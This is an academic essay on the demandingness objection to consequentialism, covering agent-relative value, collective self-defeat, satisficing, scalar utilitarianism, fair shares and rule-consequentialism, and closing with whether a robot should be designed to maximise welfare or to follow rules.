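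Hurka thinks the permission may also shrink. Suppose someone has spent his working life passing up chances to help others when he would have lost little by helping. He can now give another person a benefit nine times as large as his own loss. Usually he would have to help only if the benefit were at least ten times his loss, but his record may mean that he has to help now. Hurka compares this with people who feel on retirement that it is time to "give back". He adds that no record of selfishness could oblige a person to die to save two strangers.

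Hurka also sets a limit in the other direction, holding that a person must still save a life if the sacrifice is no greater than dirty clothes, however much she has already sacrificed. Yet he thinks that someone facing hundreds of ponds may eventually stop. These two claims seem to conflict if she loses only a set of clothes in each rescue. If $M$ can keep rising, she will eventually be permitted to let a child drown to spare her clothes. If it can't, she might never be permitted to stop. Hurka could keep both claims by saying that later rescues require a greater sacrifice. Ruined clothes are a small loss to someone with a full wardrobe and a free afternoon, but she would have neither after several hundred rescues.

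## Letting each agent's aims differ: agent-relative value

A prerogative permits the novelist to do something other than bring about the best outcome. In 1982 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen explored a different view, in which people must always bring about the best outcome but each person ranks outcomes from her own position. If the finished book ranks highest from the novelist's position, she does the best she can by finishing it, although a stranger would be right to rank aid to the ten people higher. Agent-relative value is value that an outcome can have relative to one person and lack relative to another. James Dreier, Douglas Portmore and other philosophers have since used this idea to restate many moral theories as forms of consequentialism.

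### Two fathers and one sum of money

Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, illustrates Sen's idea with two fathers, Jones and Smith. Each father's ranking of outcomes gives extra weight to his own children's welfare. Suppose each counts his own son's welfare three times, and Jones has some money to spend on his son Tommy, on Smith's son, or on both.

| Jones spends the money on | Tommy gains | Smith's son gains | Total welfare | Jones's ranking | Smith's ranking |
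|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tommy | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Both boys | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Smith's son | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Act utilitarianism requires Jones to spend the money on Smith's son, but the agent-relative theory requires him to spend it on Tommy. It would also require Smith to spend the money on his own son if it were his. The theory does not favour either father, since both follow the same rule. Both must still give weight to other people's children. If Smith's son would gain 16 units, helping him would come first in Jones's own ranking.

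This gives a consequentialist form to the associative duties that Brink thought consequentialists could not explain. It can do the same for constraints, as Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, explains. Suppose that John may not kill one person to stop George from killing two, and that George may not kill one to stop John from killing two. Let $J_1$ be the outcome in which John kills one person, $G_2$ the outcome in which George kills two, and so on. If everyone shares a single ranking, it must put $G_2$ above $J_1$ and $J_2$ above $G_1$. But it is surely better for either man to kill one person than two, so

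$$J_1 > J_2 > G_1 > G_2 > J_1,$$

which makes $J_1$ better than itself. The contradiction disappears if John and George have separate rankings, in which each man's own killings count as especially bad.

### Two rankings for one person

With only one ranking, Jones has a duty to favour Tommy, and being generous to Smith's son would be wrong. To allow him a choice, Portmore and others give each agent two rankings. On a dual-ranking theory, an act is permissible if no alternative beats it both on total welfare and on the agent's own ranking. Jones may then choose any of the three options in the table, because any option that scores higher than another on one ranking scores lower on the other. But he may not waste half the money if Tommy would then gain only 2 and Smith's son only 1. That would score 3 on total welfare and 7 on Jones's ranking, and spending all the money on the two boys without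 waste scores higher on both.

When the agent's own ranking multiplies her welfare by $M$, this rule is equivalent to Kagan's formula for Scheffler's prerogative. An alternative with a higher total also ranks above her act on her own ranking exactly when others lose more than $M$ times what she gains from the act. With an $M$ of 10, the donor may therefore keep any income from 600 to 6,000 dollars. If she kept more than 6,000, giving more would be better on both rankings. If she kept less than 600, giving more would be worse on both.

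Meacham (2022), in *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent*, examines a stricter rule, on which an act is permissible only if it comes top of at least one ranking. The donor could then keep exactly 600 dollars or exactly 6,000, but it would be wrong to keep 3,000. Meacham's own example uses Sider's pair of rankings, by total welfare and by the welfare of everyone except the agent. A parent can work overtime to buy a birthday present:

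| Overtime | Parent | Child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One week | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Two weeks | 7 | 12 | 19 |

Doing no overtime produces the highest total welfare, and two weeks is best for the child. One week is best by neither measure, so the parent may make a large sacrifice or none, but not a modest one. Portmore defends a similar verdict on the grounds that one week is an inefficient sacrifice. The parent gives up 2 units of welfare and the child gains 1, whereas with two weeks the parent gives up 3 and the child gains 2. Meacham replies that, by this reasoning, it would be wrong for a parent to buy a birthday present if selling a leg to pay for college would help the child more efficiently.

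The looser rule permits one week of overtime, because two weeks only ties with it on total welfare. But if the child's welfare after two weeks were 12.5, two weeks would beat one on both rankings, and choosing the modest present would be wrong again. Adding a third ranking that counted the parent's own welfare ten times would solve this, because one week beats two on that ranking. With enough rankings, a theory of this kind can probably match most people's judgments about permissible sacrifice, but it is less clear that the rankings explain those judgments.

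### Good relative to whom?

Sen compares moral evaluation with looking at a mountain. Everest may be beautiful from five miles south but not from five miles east, and both judgments can be objectively correct. Regan replies that both viewers can be right because different patterns of light reach them. When Tommy breaks his leg, Jones calls it terrible and Smith calls it a shame, but they are judging the same injury, and Regan finds nothing that corresponds to the different patterns of light. The closest he can come to Sen's idea is that Jones ought to care more about the leg than Smith does, which he regards as a different idea.

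Mark Schroeder asks what "good relative to Jones" could mean. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, explains the difficulty by contrasting this phrase with the familiar "good for". Eating two bowls of ice cream may be better for Jones than eating three, but a theory that requires people to do what is best for themselves is egoism. Schroeder points out that egoists are not attracted by the idea that makes consequentialism appealing, which is that a person may always do what is best. "Good relative to" must therefore mean something else, but critics say they understand it no better than "orange relative to Jones".

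The most promising answer uses the idea that Regan put aside. On a view defended by Michael Smith and Portmore, one outcome is better than another relative to Jones if and only if he has stronger reasons to want it. This fits parents well, and even Emet, who criticises the project, accepts that a child's suffering deserves more concern from the child's own parent than from a stranger. But he thinks the view fits constraints badly, because a murder he commits does not deserve more of his disapproval than one George commits. He also thinks a good deed does not deserve more of his favour because he would be the one doing it, since somebody who insisted on helping a stranger when another person could help slightly more would be looking for glory.

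Emet concludes that constraints restated in this way look like a fussy concern with one's own moral cleanliness, a motive that Williams said George need not have. A better explanation would refer to the victim, whose dignity or rights give her a claim against being killed.

Howard argues that constraints do not require agent-relative value. In his example, Lois Lane's phone has enough battery for one call, and she doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. If she values Superman's arrival at 10 and Clark's at 1, and is 99 per cent sure of getting whichever man she calls, the expected value of calling Superman is 9.91 and that of calling Clark is 1.09. The same man would come either way, but she clearly ought to call Superman. Howard infers that the value of an expected outcome can depend on how the agent thinks of it. A ranking that everyone shares could then treat "I myself kill someone"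 as worse than "someone else kills several people". This avoids Schroeder's question about "good relative to", but Emet's complaint seems to apply too, because it is still unclear why a killing should be so much worse when the killer thinks of it as his own.

### Does the ranking explain anything?

A theory can be restated by building whatever it treats as relevant to right action into the ranking, so that the right act always comes first. In Broome's case of the promises, for example, your own broken promise ranks as worse, relative to you, than five broken by other people. Critics object that if almost any theory can be restated this way, restating one doesn't explain why its verdicts are correct. Regan notes that Sen's formal framework would allow a theory that required Jones to value wilderness and Smith to value energy-intensive activities, with nothing about the two men to explain the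 difference.

Regan's main argument is that agent-relative value cannot explain why acts are right, as goodness can in ordinary consequentialism. If Jones called spending the money on Tommy simply "best", he would have to say that Smith acted rightly in favouring his own son but produced a worse result. He could not then explain why Smith's act was right, because the explanation would rely on a ranking he thinks is mistaken. If "good relative to Jones" only means "what Jones must bring about", it does not explain why he must. If it describes a real kind of value that depends on position, like beauty seen from the south, Jones can see that an outcome is good relative to him and bad relative to Smith. He still needs a reason to act on the first fact instead of the second, and being Jones does not obviously give him one. Regan admits that this last argument is weaker than the others.

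Smith and Portmore can give Jones a reason, because on their view his ranking records what he has most reason to want. But then his reasons to care about Tommy provide the explanation, and the talk of value adds little. If a critic doubts that the novelist has a special reason to finish her book, saying that the finished book ranks first relative to her will not help. Restating a theory in these terms shows that partiality and constraints are consistent with a duty to bring about the best outcome, once "best" has a new meaning, but not that either is justified.

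Regan also thinks the restated theories misdescribe why parents favour their children. Most parents would admit that a benefit to a neighbour's child is as good as the same benefit to their own, yet they feel entitled to help their own.

A more practical objection is that the theory can require people to advise others to act wrongly. Suppose Jones asks Smith how to spend the money. Smith must bring about what is best relative to him, so he must advise Jones to spend it on Smith's son, even though the same theory says this would be wrong for Jones to do. Utilitarians may also have to give insincere advice, for example to a contrary friend who always does the opposite, but they aim to get the friend to act rightly, whereas Smith aims to get Jones to act wrongly. A constraint against insincerity would deal with advice, but people influence one another in many other ways, so a defender of the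 theory would need many more constraints.

### Reasons that people share

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, thinks it is a mistake to divide reasons into those that belong to one person and those that belong to everyone. The division leaves out values that arise because people can understand and share one another's ends. She calls these values intersubjective. They depend on people caring about them, but they don't belong to one person alone.

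Korsgaard tests this on the ambitions that Nagel thought gave reasons only to the people who had them. Suppose she wants to write a book on Kant's ethics that is good enough to be required reading in every ethics class. Part of her ambition is the thought that *someone* should write such a book, which others can share. She also wants to be the one who writes it. Korsgaard argues that this second desire is not a source of reasons, even though it may be what motivates her to work. If it were, she would have a reason to stop other Kant scholars from writing the book first. Similarly, a man who loves his wife may want to be the one who makes her happy, but if he tried to prevent anyone else from doing so, he would no longer be acting out of love.

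Some ambitions aim at things the world does not need, such as climbing a mountain in Korsgaard's example. But a climber can explain what she finds in the views, the struggle with the elements and the mastery of fear, and someone who has never wanted to climb can understand her. Other people therefore have some reason to help her, out of respect for her as a person and not because her climb is important. This can become a reason to act when she is nearby and needs help.

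This gives the novelist no special reason to prefer her own book to someone else's. Korsgaard's further claim that values do not add up across people does give her some protection. The novelist's project is good for her, and each of the ten people's projects is good for that person, but the sum is not good for anybody, so there is no total of 20,050 units to weigh against her book. This avoids the demand to maximise more completely than any weighting does, but it has a serious drawback. Most people would think that the novelist had a weaker case for finishing her book if she could help ten thousand people instead of ten, and it is hard to explain why on Korsgaard's view.

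Someone should help Tommy and someone should help Smith's son, but Korsgaard's account of love also doesn't settle which of them Jones should help if he can help only one. Korsgaard allows that friendships, marriages and communities create claims of their own, so Jones's relationship with Tommy may create a claim on him. But that claim gives Jones a reason that a passer-by lacks, which is much of what defenders of agent-relative reasons wanted to say.

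### When every parent succeeds

In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, Parfit asks whether people could achieve their moral aims less well by doing what they believe they ought to do. He argues that this happens to people who put their own children first. Suppose Jones and Smith can each give either 1 unit of welfare to his own son or 2 units to the other's son. They cannot communicate, and neither can affect what the other does.

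| | Smith gives 1 to his own son | Smith gives 2 to Tommy |
|---|---|---|
| **Jones gives 1 to Tommy** | Tommy 1, Smith's son 1 | Tommy 3, Smith's son 0 |
| **Jones gives 2 to Smith's son** | Tommy 0, Smith's son 3 | Tommy 2, Smith's son 2 |

Whatever Smith does, Tommy gets 1 more unit if Jones favours him, and the same is true of Smith and his son. So if each father aims to do the best he can for his own son, each boy will get 1, whereas each would have got 2 if the fathers had helped each other's sons. The case has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, except that neither father is selfish. Each father's preference for his own son must also be fairly strong, because a father who counted his own son's welfare less than twice as much as the other boy's would help the other boy.

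Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if everyone's success in following it causes the aims it gives each person to be less well achieved. Each father fails by his own standard, since his own son ends up worse off, so the objection does not assume that total welfare is what matters. Act utilitarianism avoids the problem because it gives both fathers the same aim, so each would give 2 units to the other's son.

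Cases with only two parents are rare, but cases with many are common. Suppose that each of 100 parents can give 1 unit to her own child or pay it into a fund that benefits all 100 children by 0.02 each. Every child gets 2 if all the parents pay and only 1 if none do. But whatever the others do, a parent who pays leaves her own child 0.98 worse off than if she had not. Parfit finds the same pattern among fishermen who overfish to feed their families, lawyers who put their own clients first and governments that put their own citizens first.

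Parfit proposes to revise ordinary morality only where it is self-defeating in this way. Ideally, everyone should do whatever would better achieve each person's aims, so Jones and Smith should help each other's sons. When some people won't cooperate, a person should still do so if enough others will. In the example of the fund, "enough" is 51 contributors, because each contributor's child then gets 1.02, which is more than if nobody had paid. A parent who expects fewer contributors may look after her own child. Parfit accepts that parents' love can lead to worse outcomes, but he doesn't conclude that they should love their children less. If two strangers each had four children in mortal danger, and each could save either one of their own or three of the other's, loving parents might save only two children when they could have saved six.

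Agent-relative consequentialism faces the same problem. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, discusses an example by Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau in which Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless somebody gives them a drug. Each has one dose, which will prevent one killing if they take it themselves and two if they give it to the other. A theory that requires each to minimise their own killings requires both to take their own dose, so each kills two children, although each would have killed only one if they had exchanged doses.

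Hammerton solves this by adapting Parfit's revision so that cooperation ranks highest for everyone in such cases. He denies that this is ad hoc, because Parfit had independent reasons to think that a moral theory must consider what people do together. Still, it is a clear example of adjusting a ranking to get the answer one already wanted. Hammerton also notes that several critics think ordinary morality can already avoid self-defeat, and that Parfit made a significant concession to them in 1986.

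Parfit's argument assumes that morality is a collective code, which has to succeed when everyone follows it. An egoist can reply that his theory is only about what is rational for each individual. That reply is less plausible for a theory of morality, and Kantians and many others cannot give it. Even so, the argument is weaker against permissions than against duties. If Jones may favour Tommy but need not, morality does not require the worse result, and both fathers may cooperate. Parfit can only object that morality also permits them to refuse.

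The argument relies on each father's aim of helping his own son, so it does not show that agent-relative reasons are illusory. Parfit considered a wholly neutral morality, in which everyone would promote everyone's aims equally, and said that his argument did not establish it. Most people's aims might be better achieved if everyone followed such a morality, but some people's would not, probably including those of the donor with 60,000 dollars. Jones and Smith both gain when they stop favouring their own sons, but people living on 600 dollars a year can do little for the donor's children in return.

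## Requiring less than the best

Agent-relative theories give different people different rankings of outcomes. A utilitarian who wants to keep one impartial ranking for everyone could instead drop the requirement to bring about the best outcome. Satisficing theories require only a good enough outcome, and scalar utilitarianism requires nothing. Liam Murphy's theory requires each person to do only a fair share of the good, and rule-consequentialism requires people to follow the rules that would do the most good if nearly everyone accepted them.

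An invented case shows how these theories differ. Rising water has trapped six people in a mine, and you can bring them out one at a time. You and each of the six would lose 100 units of welfare by dying. Every trip injures you more than the last, and the sixth will kill you.

| People saved | Cost to you of the latest trip | Your total cost | Net gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
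| 2 | 4 | 5 | 195 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 285 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 | 370 |
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 450 |
| 6 | 50 | 100 | 500 |

Act utilitarianism requires you to save all six, because even on the last trip someone gains 100 units and you lose only the 50 you have left. Most people would say you must make the first trip but need not make the sixth.

### Good enough outcomes

Michael Slote borrowed the idea of satisficing from economics, where it means settling for an option that is good enough. A shopper who buys the first decent coat she finds, because looking further would take all day, is still trying to do as well as she can overall. Slote also defends what Mulgan calls blatant satisficing, choosing a worse option while knowing that a better one is available. However, the economist Herbert Simon, whose work on firms is a standard source for satisficing, thought that a firm with several acceptable options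 would take the best one it knew of.

In Slote's moral theory, an act is right if its outcome is good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". Either people's lives in the outcome are reasonably good by absolute standards, or the agent has achieved a reasonable share, say two thirds, of the greatest improvement she could make. In the mine, the greatest improvement is 500 units, and two thirds of that is about 333, so on the second meaning you must save four people and may then stop.

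This is a believable answer, but the rule gives it only because of how your sacrifice happens to increase. Suppose you could free all six people by pressing a button, without sacrificing anything. The rule would let you press a different button that freed only four. Suppose instead that gas in the tunnel will kill you if you go in at all, but that you would live long enough to bring everyone out. The greatest improvement is again 500 units, and you would have to save five people to achieve two thirds of it. The rule would therefore require you to give your life, and would excuse you only from the sixth trip, which would involve no further sacrifice.

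Mulgan imagines Achilles in a locked room with a computer that will lift however many people he specifies out of poverty, without any sacrifice on his part. Achilles types a large number that is well short of everyone in poverty and explains that it is good enough. Slote approves of a similar choice by Eric, a dead warrior whom the gods offer any wish. Eric asks them to make his family fairly well-off, although they could have made his family as well-off as possible. Mulgan points out that Eric also leaves everybody outside his family in whatever misery they were in.

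Slote thinks a person can have a reason to settle for less because she does not need more or is satisfied with what she has. These reasons make sense when she is the one who goes without, but Achilles cannot appeal to them, because the people he leaves in poverty need more and are not satisfied.

Bradley (2006) raises a more serious objection in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, that every version of the theory permits people to prevent a better outcome by bringing about a merely acceptable one. If four survivors are good enough and all six people are about to walk out of the mine unaided, the theory permits you to block the exit after the fourth.

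### Good enough efforts

Mulgan thinks "good enough" sounds right in morality because people usually apply it to effort. He imagines two doctors in an overcrowded emergency ward. Steady tires easily and stops, exhausted, with many patients still waiting. Speedy has treated twice as many patients as Steady and still feels fresh, but stops to rest, leaving a few urgent cases untreated. Only Steady deserves a rest, even though Speedy has done more good.

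Richard Yetter Chappell (2017) builds a theory on this idea by limiting the burdens morality can require. You may choose an act if every better alternative is both more burdensome than it and over the limit. With a limit of 30 units, you must save four people from the mine and may stop there. If the rescues impose no burden, you must save all six, and if going in at all would kill you, you may stay outside. You may never block the exit, because standing aside would be better and no more burdensome. The theory meets Bradley's objection and gives believable answers in every version of the case so far.

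Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, argues that Chappell's limit is still a mistake. Suppose the fifth trip cost you only 1 unit. It would take your total from 30 to 31, so you would be allowed to let the fifth person drown to avoid a loss no greater than the one you had to accept to save the first. Weber also discusses an example from Joe Slater. You have sacrificed a leg to escape from a trap so that you can stop a runaway trolley. You can stop it by pushing either a heavy man or a sandbag in front of it, but the sandbag is slightly further away. If losing your leg has already taken you past the limit, Chappell's theory allows you to push the man to spare yourself a few more painful steps.

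Weber also thinks the limit is too strict about small burdens and too lax about large ones. In his first example, he has a spare bouquet that his elderly neighbour would mildly enjoy, but it is raining and his chair is comfortable. The burden of taking her the flowers is well below any sensible limit, so Chappell's theory requires it, though hardly anyone would blame him for staying in. In his second, he is stuck on a railway track and can save himself only by blowing up a crowded train. He must let the train hit him, even though that is as great a burden as there could be.

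His alternative compares each extra burden with the extra good it would do. If $a$ is better and more burdensome than $b$, the ratio is

$$\frac{\text{good}(a) - \text{good}(b)}{\text{burden}(a) - \text{burden}(b)},$$

and $b$ is wrong if the ratio is high enough. It is also wrong to choose an act when a better one would be no more burdensome. Suppose that anything above 5 is high enough. Going from three rescues to four adds 85 units of good for 15 of burden, a ratio of about 5.7, so you must make the fourth trip. Going from four to five adds 80 for 20, a ratio of 4, so you may stop. If the fifth trip cost only 1 unit, the ratio would be 99 and you would have to go back in.

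Weber acknowledges that his rule has the same structure as Scheffler's prerogative. On these figures, it amounts to letting you count your own interests six times. It therefore has the same problem with harming people, because taken by itself it would let you kill up to six people to save your own life. Weber justifies the rule differently, however. He takes the demandingness objection to be about when people deserve moral blame, so a utilitarian can accept the ratio and still believe that you have most reason to save all six.

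Utilitarians may welcome this, but it would not satisfy Case, whose objection concerns what people have most reason to do. If you have most reason to go back for the sixth person and die, calling your refusal permissible doesn't change that. Weber would have to reply that blame matters in its own right. That seems plausible, since many people who stop at four would care a great deal whether they had done wrong.

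### Better and worse without right and wrong

Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, argues that consequentialists should evaluate acts only as better or worse. Saving five people is better than saving four, but on his view there is no point on the scale at which an act becomes right or fulfils your duty. He keeps act utilitarianism's ranking of acts but drops its claim that every act below the best is wrong.

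Scalar utilitarianism does not require the donor to give away 59,400 dollars, so the first premise of the demandingness objection doesn't apply to it. But it also doesn't require you to make the first trip into the mine, even though you would lose only 1 unit and save somebody from drowning. Norcross answers that an outcome's badness gives people as much reason to avoid it as its wrongness would.

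Case uses this answer against him. Under maximising utilitarianism, people have decisive reason not to murder for profit. If their reasons are just as strong under scalar utilitarianism, those reasons are decisive there too. But under scalar utilitarianism people also have reasons of the same kind to give all their spare income to famine relief, so those reasons must be decisive as well. Case describes the reasons for giving and for not murdering as the same, which seems too strong, because a utilitarian's reasons should vary with the amount of good at stake. His conclusion needs only the weaker claim that you have more reason to go into the mine than to stay out, since each trip makes things better overall, unless you have reasons of some other kind.

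A scalar utilitarian could say that her theory at least spares the donor guilt and blame. Case replies that a maximiser can say this too. Smart, who defended strict act utilitarianism, thought people should stop asking who is responsible and ask whom it would be useful to blame.

Scalar utilitarianism, then, removes the objection's target more than it answers the objection. This can satisfy someone who only wanted to deny that the donor acts wrongly, but the donor may want to know how much is enough, and Norcross can tell her only that more would be better. Lawlor (2009) concludes that the most anyone can say for the scalar view is that it is the most honest form of consequentialism, because it involves no pretence that permissibility matters.

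In *Morality by degrees*, Norcross (2020) gives words such as "right" and "permissible" a limited use. Their meaning varies with context, and they may be useful because many people find simple commands easier to follow than reasons of varying strength. Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right*, suggests that a genuinely scalar theory must avoid positive claims that any act is right, required, permissible or forbidden. Allowing such claims also revives the demandingness objection. If someone could truly say in some context that you must make the sixth trip, you can ask whether that is too much to demand. *Degrees and Demands* takes a position between these two, holding that morality does make demands but sometimes makes them in degrees. The demand to save the first person could then be very strong and the demand to save the sixth very weak.

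### Fair shares

Murphy thinks that other people's failure to help should not increase how much morality requires of you. On his cooperative principle, everyone must do as much good as possible when everyone else does too. When others don't, you need to sacrifice only as much as you would if they did, but within that limit you must still do the most good you can.

Suppose two people are at the entrance to the mine. If both did their duty, each would save three people and lose 15 units. If the other person goes home, you may stop after three, although you would lose only another 15 units by making a fourth trip. If nobody else was ever there, your fair share is the whole task, so the principle requires you to save all six people even though you will die.

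The principle can also require too little. Suppose you and another person can save a stranger's life at a total cost of 20 dollars, and the other person refuses to pay his 10. The principle requires you to pay no more than your own 10, which is not enough to save the stranger, so it permits you to let the stranger die. The refusal is unfair to you, but the stranger had no part in it. Mulgan, Richard Arneson and Victor Tadros have all raised cases of this kind.

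Fair shares also depend on facts that hardly seem relevant to what a donor should give. Suppose there are nine people on 600 dollars for every donor on 60,000. If every donor complied, they would do the most good by bringing everyone to 6,540 dollars, so each donor's share is 53,460. If there are instead nine donors for every poor person, each donor's share is only 5,940. When hardly anyone else gives, a donor's next dollar may do the same good in both cases, yet she would have to count the people who are not helping to know what she owes. Mulgan raises this objection with different figures and calls it the Wrong Facts Objection.

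Murphy considers a rich minority in a very poor country and doubts that people would object in the same way to heavy demands on its members. This may be true, since the members would at least share the burden. But it does not explain why a donor should owe so little when many others could give but don't.

Mulgan also argues that the principle makes a famine's cause matter too much. If full compliance would have prevented a famine, he says, then nobody's fair share includes relieving it. Murphy could answer that people should work out their shares from the present situation, whatever caused it, and this seems to answer the objection.

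The deeper disagreement is about what a benevolent person is trying to do. Murphy thinks the aim is to promote the good together with others. Mulgan finds this natural when a group works on something that will benefit all its members, but not when people give to Oxfam. He would like others to give too because more people would then have enough to eat. The principle is more convincing as an account of what the two people at the mine owe each other than of what they owe the people inside.

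### Rules for nearly everyone

*Hooker's Ideal Code and the Sacrifice Problem* (Lawlor, 2004) quotes the best-known version of rule-consequentialism, from Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). On this version, an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the highest expected value, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalised it. Internalising a rule means becoming disposed to follow it, not just knowing what it says. The Stanford entry gives 90 per cent as an example of a large enough majority.

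Teaching people a rule takes effort, and a very demanding rule takes more. Suppose that in the mine example a society could bring up nearly everyone to obey any of the following rules, with the teaching effort shown per emergency in which somebody uses the rule.

| Rule | Net gain from the rescues | Cost of teaching | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save at least three | 285 | 20 | 265 |
| Save at least four | 370 | 40 | 330 |
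| Save at least five | 450 | 140 | 310 |
| Save all six | 500 | 400 | 100 |

The second rule is best, so you may stop after four trips. The theory is still impartial, because your losses count no more than anyone else's. It permits you to stop because of the burden of turning ordinary people into people who would go back in.

Disobedience matters as well as the burden of teaching, since a society could adopt a strict rule and tolerate frequent violations. The Stanford entry asks whether a demanding rule that people obeyed 30 per cent of the time might do more good than an easier one they obeyed 80 per cent of the time. In the mine example, the easier rule would do more good. If people who broke either rule saved no one, a rule requiring them to save all six would gain 150 units on average, and a rule requiring them to save four would gain 296.

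The answer is different for donors. A rule to give 59,400 dollars a year would gain about 28 units on average if donors obeyed it 30 per cent of the time, provided there were enough poor people for each dollar to keep doing the same good. A rule to give 6,000 would gain about 8 if they obeyed it 80 per cent of the time. The stricter rule is better unless the burden of teaching it is at least 20 units greater per donor each year, which is over four times what a donor loses by giving nearly everything away. So the burden of teaching strict rules may be a much better reason to limit what people must do in emergencies than to limit what the rich must give to the poor.

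Hooker suggested that if well-off people each gave perhaps a tenth of their income, there might be enough to feed the world. Mulgan replies that people who had just escaped starvation would still gain more from further money than the rich would lose. He imagines a country, Shareland, where everyone reports their income honestly, pays anything above the average into a common fund and works just as hard as before. Shareland is physically and technologically possible. The obstacle is human selfishness, and a rule-consequentialist needs to know how far upbringing could reduce it. Existing welfare states show that people will accept some redistribution, but not how much they could learn to accept.

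Another difficulty arises when most people do not follow the best code. People following a rule to give a tenth might give a tenth whatever others did, or they might give more when others gave nothing. If the rule required them to do as much good as possible whenever others failed to comply, it would have the same implications as act utilitarianism in the actual world. Hooker argues in *Brink, Kagan, Utilitarianism and Self-Sacrifice* that rule-utilitarianism is considerably less demanding than act utilitarianism. He also considers the objection that following ideal rules in a non-ideal world could lead to disaster. He answers, following Richard Brandt, that the best code would include a rule requiring people to prevent disasters.

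This rule is sensible, but it may bring the demands back. The extreme poverty of millions of people seems to be a disaster, and it will continue after the donor has given her tenth. If she must help to prevent it whatever the sacrifice, she is back near 600 dollars. Hooker therefore needs the rule to limit sacrifice, and the limit must again depend on what people could learn to accept. He also notes that the rules must be fairly general, because infinitely specific ones would always match act utilitarianism.

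Even if the calculation supports Hooker's conclusion, the resulting reason can seem remote from the choice. You are at the entrance to the mine after the fourth trip, and the fifth person is calling. On Hooker's view, you may go home because it would have been too burdensome to bring up a generation of people who would go back. Most people would rather say that you may go home because you have already lost a great deal.

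### Mulgan's verdict

Mulgan concludes that Hooker, Murphy and Slote all fail to answer the demandingness objection. He argues that Slote's theory fails because it limits how much good a person must do, and the amount of good an act does is a poor guide to how much she sacrifices by doing it. Such a limit will sometimes excuse her from easy acts and require terrible sacrifices. We can see which theories take sacrifice into account by varying how much you would sacrifice in the mine case while keeping six lives at stake.

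| Theory | Trips as described | Rescues are free | Going in is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Save six | Save six | Save six |
| Satisficing, at two thirds | Save four | Save four | Save five |
| Scalar utilitarianism | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| Murphy, with no other rescuer | Save six | Save six | Save six |
| Chappell, with a limit of 30 | Save four | Save six | May stay out |
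| Weber, with a ratio above 5 | Save four | Save six | May stay out |
| Hooker, with the teaching costs above | Save four | Probably save six | Probably may stay out |

Slote's rule lowers the total good you must produce, regardless of who makes the sacrifice. Murphy limits your sacrifice only when somebody else should have shared it. Chappell and Weber take your sacrifice into account directly, while Hooker does so through its effects on what people can learn. Chappell and Weber would disagree if seven people were in the mine and going in would kill you. Weber's ratio would then be 6, so you would have to go in, whereas Chappell's limit would let you stay out however many people were inside.

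Mulgan doubts that a consequentialist can simply add a limit on effort or sacrifice. Saying that morality never requires too great a sacrifice repeats that it has limits without explaining them. The limit also depends on costs to the agent, not just on how good the outcome is. Mulgan does not think the search for an explanation is hopeless, and he proposes that the sacrifice morality requires need not rise in proportion to the good at stake. Weber's appeal to blame is another way to keep the ranking of outcomes impartial. But he still has to explain why your loss of 20 units excuses you from blame when the person you leave behind loses 100, and it is hard to see how he could do so without giving your loss a significance it lacks in the impartial ranking.

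## Should an artificial agent be designed to maximise aggregate welfare?

A robot that lost nothing by going back into the mine for the sixth person would not seem to need prerogatives, fair shares or limits on sacrifice, since these protect agents who have something to lose. But even if act utilitarianism is true, it does not follow that engineers should build robots to maximise aggregate welfare, because an agent that always tries to do the most good may do less good than one with other aims.

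### The most useful motives

Robert Adams made the general point in *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976). Motive utilitarianism holds that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility. His example is Jack, an art lover visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. Jack planned to stay for the morning, but he is so excited that he stays all day and even studies carvings he doesn't much enjoy. He will miss dinner, drive for hours in the dark and have trouble finding a room. He knows he would be happier on balance if he skipped those carvings and left.

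Suppose Jack's enthusiasm lets him gain 100 units of welfare from the best parts of the cathedral, but he then loses 15 by staying too long. If he cared more about maximising welfare, he would leave on time but enjoy everything less, and might gain only 70. His enthusiasm is the better motive by 15 units, although it leads him to act wrongly by act-utilitarian standards. Juan's unplanned trip to see his wife had the same structure. Adams stresses that Jack's extra enjoyment is an effect of the enthusiasm that keeps him there, not of looking at the carvings, so it cannot make his staying right.

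Adams argues that if Jack added a stronger concern for utility to his love of the cathedral, he would probably enjoy life less, as people who are anxious to maximise utility tend to do. This argument depends on human psychology and would not apply to a robot that enjoyed nothing, so an engineer would need other reasons to think that a maximising motive would do less good.

An artificial agent designed to maximise welfare may produce less of it than one that follows rules, because it can miscalculate. Suppose a robot calculates on 1,000 occasions that breaking a promise would do more good than keeping it. Breaking the promise gains 1 unit of welfare on each of the 990 occasions when the robot is right, but loses 200 on each of the 10 when it is wrong. The robot would do 1,010 units more good by always keeping its promises, even though breaking them is better on almost every occasion. In *Human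 Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares moral rules with the catalogue of standard openings in a chess program, which wins more often with the catalogue than by working out every move. Even if the right act is the one that maximises welfare, it can therefore be better for machines, like people, to decide what to do by some other method.

Adams also considers the defence that Jack might once have been an overscrupulous utilitarian who rightly trained himself to be more carefree, so that his lingering is only a part of that earlier right action. On this view, criticising Jack for lingering is like saying that a man who saved his life by jumping from a burning building was right to jump but wrong to hit the ground. Adams answers that the man can't choose whether to hit the ground once he has jumped, whereas Jack can still walk away from the carvings.

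If an engineer sells a robot that she can no longer alter, everything it does afterwards follows from her choice of design. A utilitarian should therefore compare the total effects of the designs available to her. The design with the best total effects may produce a robot that sometimes does less good than it could. If she can update the robot later, each update is another choice to assess in the same way.

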